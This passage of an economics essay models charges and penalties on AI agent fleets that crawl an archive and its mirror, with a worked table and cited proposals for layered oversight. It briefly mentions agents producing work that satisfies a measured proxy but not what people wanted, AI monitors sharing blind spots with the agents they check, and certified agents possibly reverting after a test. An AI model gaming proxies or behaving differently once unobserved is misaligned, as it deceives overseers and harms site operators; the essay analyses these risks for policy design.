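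In *Fee vs Fine*, people could take money and faced an equal penalty either beforehand, as a fee, or afterwards, as a fine. The fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. Some people took more under a penalty, and others stopped taking anything. If fleet owners respond the same way, the archive would do better to collect its charge in advance.

An owner might also treat the charge as permission, as the parents in Haifa did. Suppose it has been limiting its fleet to 4 units of requests a day, out of courtesy or because it fears that the archive will block it. The archive announces a charge of 1 per unit, and the owner raises its use to 9 units. In the earlier model, the five extra units are worth 17.5 to the owner. If each unit does harm of 1, the extra harm is only 5, so the change is an improvement. If each does harm of 7, the extra harm is 35, twice what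 the requests are worth to the owner. Treating a price as permission is therefore a problem mainly when the price is too low, and a charge on a proxy that misses part of the harm is likely to be too low.

A price can't make an agent less courteous if the agent only ever minimizes its bill. But a language model trained to respect websites' wishes might obey a notice asking crawlers to stay away and still treat a price list as permission to crawl. The experiments above involved people, so they can't settle whether language models would behave this way.

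### One layer among several

Tomašev and colleagues propose combining charges with other protections in four layers. One layer, market design, includes the charges, and another includes training agents to behave well. The other two are monitoring and outside regulation, which includes liability and insurance. They expect the combination to be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

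It is hard to ensure that an external charge and a built-in penalty fail independently. Suppose each fails to prevent a harm in one case out of five. If the failures are independent, both fail in only one case out of 25. But if both are based on the number of requests to the archive, they may fail in the same cases, and then the second prevents no additional harm.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect shared failures. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time. As the gap grows, agents can produce more work that satisfies a measurable proxy but not what people wanted. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots. Their model isn't specifically about externality charges, but the argument applies equally to a meter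 used to set a bill and an overseer used to set a penalty.

Catalini and colleagues still want companies to bear the cost of rare, large losses, and they want much more spending on verification. Their argument implies that both measures lose the most effectiveness where nobody can check the result. Where checking is possible, the company can log every request its agents send to any server, including the mirror, and the archive can measure how much its own site slows down, which the agents may not be able to see.

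### The archive with a price, a penalty or both

The earlier model shows how the two tools interact when the mirror is easy to use (*k* = 1/9). Each unit of requests does harm of 1 at the archive and 1.5 at the mirror. Let *c* be the total charge and penalty per unit at the archive, and let *p* be the penalty per unit at the mirror. The fleet sends 10 − *c* units in total. If *c* is greater than *p*, it sends (*c* − *p*)/*k* of them to the mirror; otherwise it sends none.

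| Arrangement | *c* | *p* | Units to archive | Units to mirror | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Charge of 1 at the archive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Penalty for all the harm at both | 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Penalty for a fifth of the harm at both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Charge, plus penalty for a fifth of the mirror's harm | 1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 12.15 |
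| Charge, plus penalty for all the mirror's harm | 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Charge, plus penalty for all the harm at both | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10.25 |

The penalty alone works well here because the company knows about both servers and its agents count both harms. Even a weak penalty helps a little. Adding a charge can undo this benefit. In the last row, the agent counts the archive's harm twice, once as a charge and once as a penalty, so the mirror looks better by comparison than it should. The company could avoid this by penalizing only the harm that the charge doesn't cover.

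The difficulty is getting the company to add a penalty at all. Without a charge, a full penalty costs the company 0.5 units of value, or $5 a day, because its agents collect slightly fewer records. With the charge, its agents could avoid the whole bill by using the mirror, so a penalty that keeps them at the archive costs the company $45 a day, nine times as much.

A discount could change that. Suppose fleets with a certified penalty for harm at the mirror pay half the usual price. The company would then earn slightly more by accepting the penalty than by moving to the mirror. It would send 9.5 units to the archive and none to the mirror, which would reduce total harm from 13.5 to 9.5.

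The archive has little reason to offer this discount, because the full charge has already driven the fleet off its server. The mirror's volunteers would have to persuade the archive, or a government would have to set prices for both the archive and the mirror. Someone would also have to check that the certified agents still avoid the mirror after the test.
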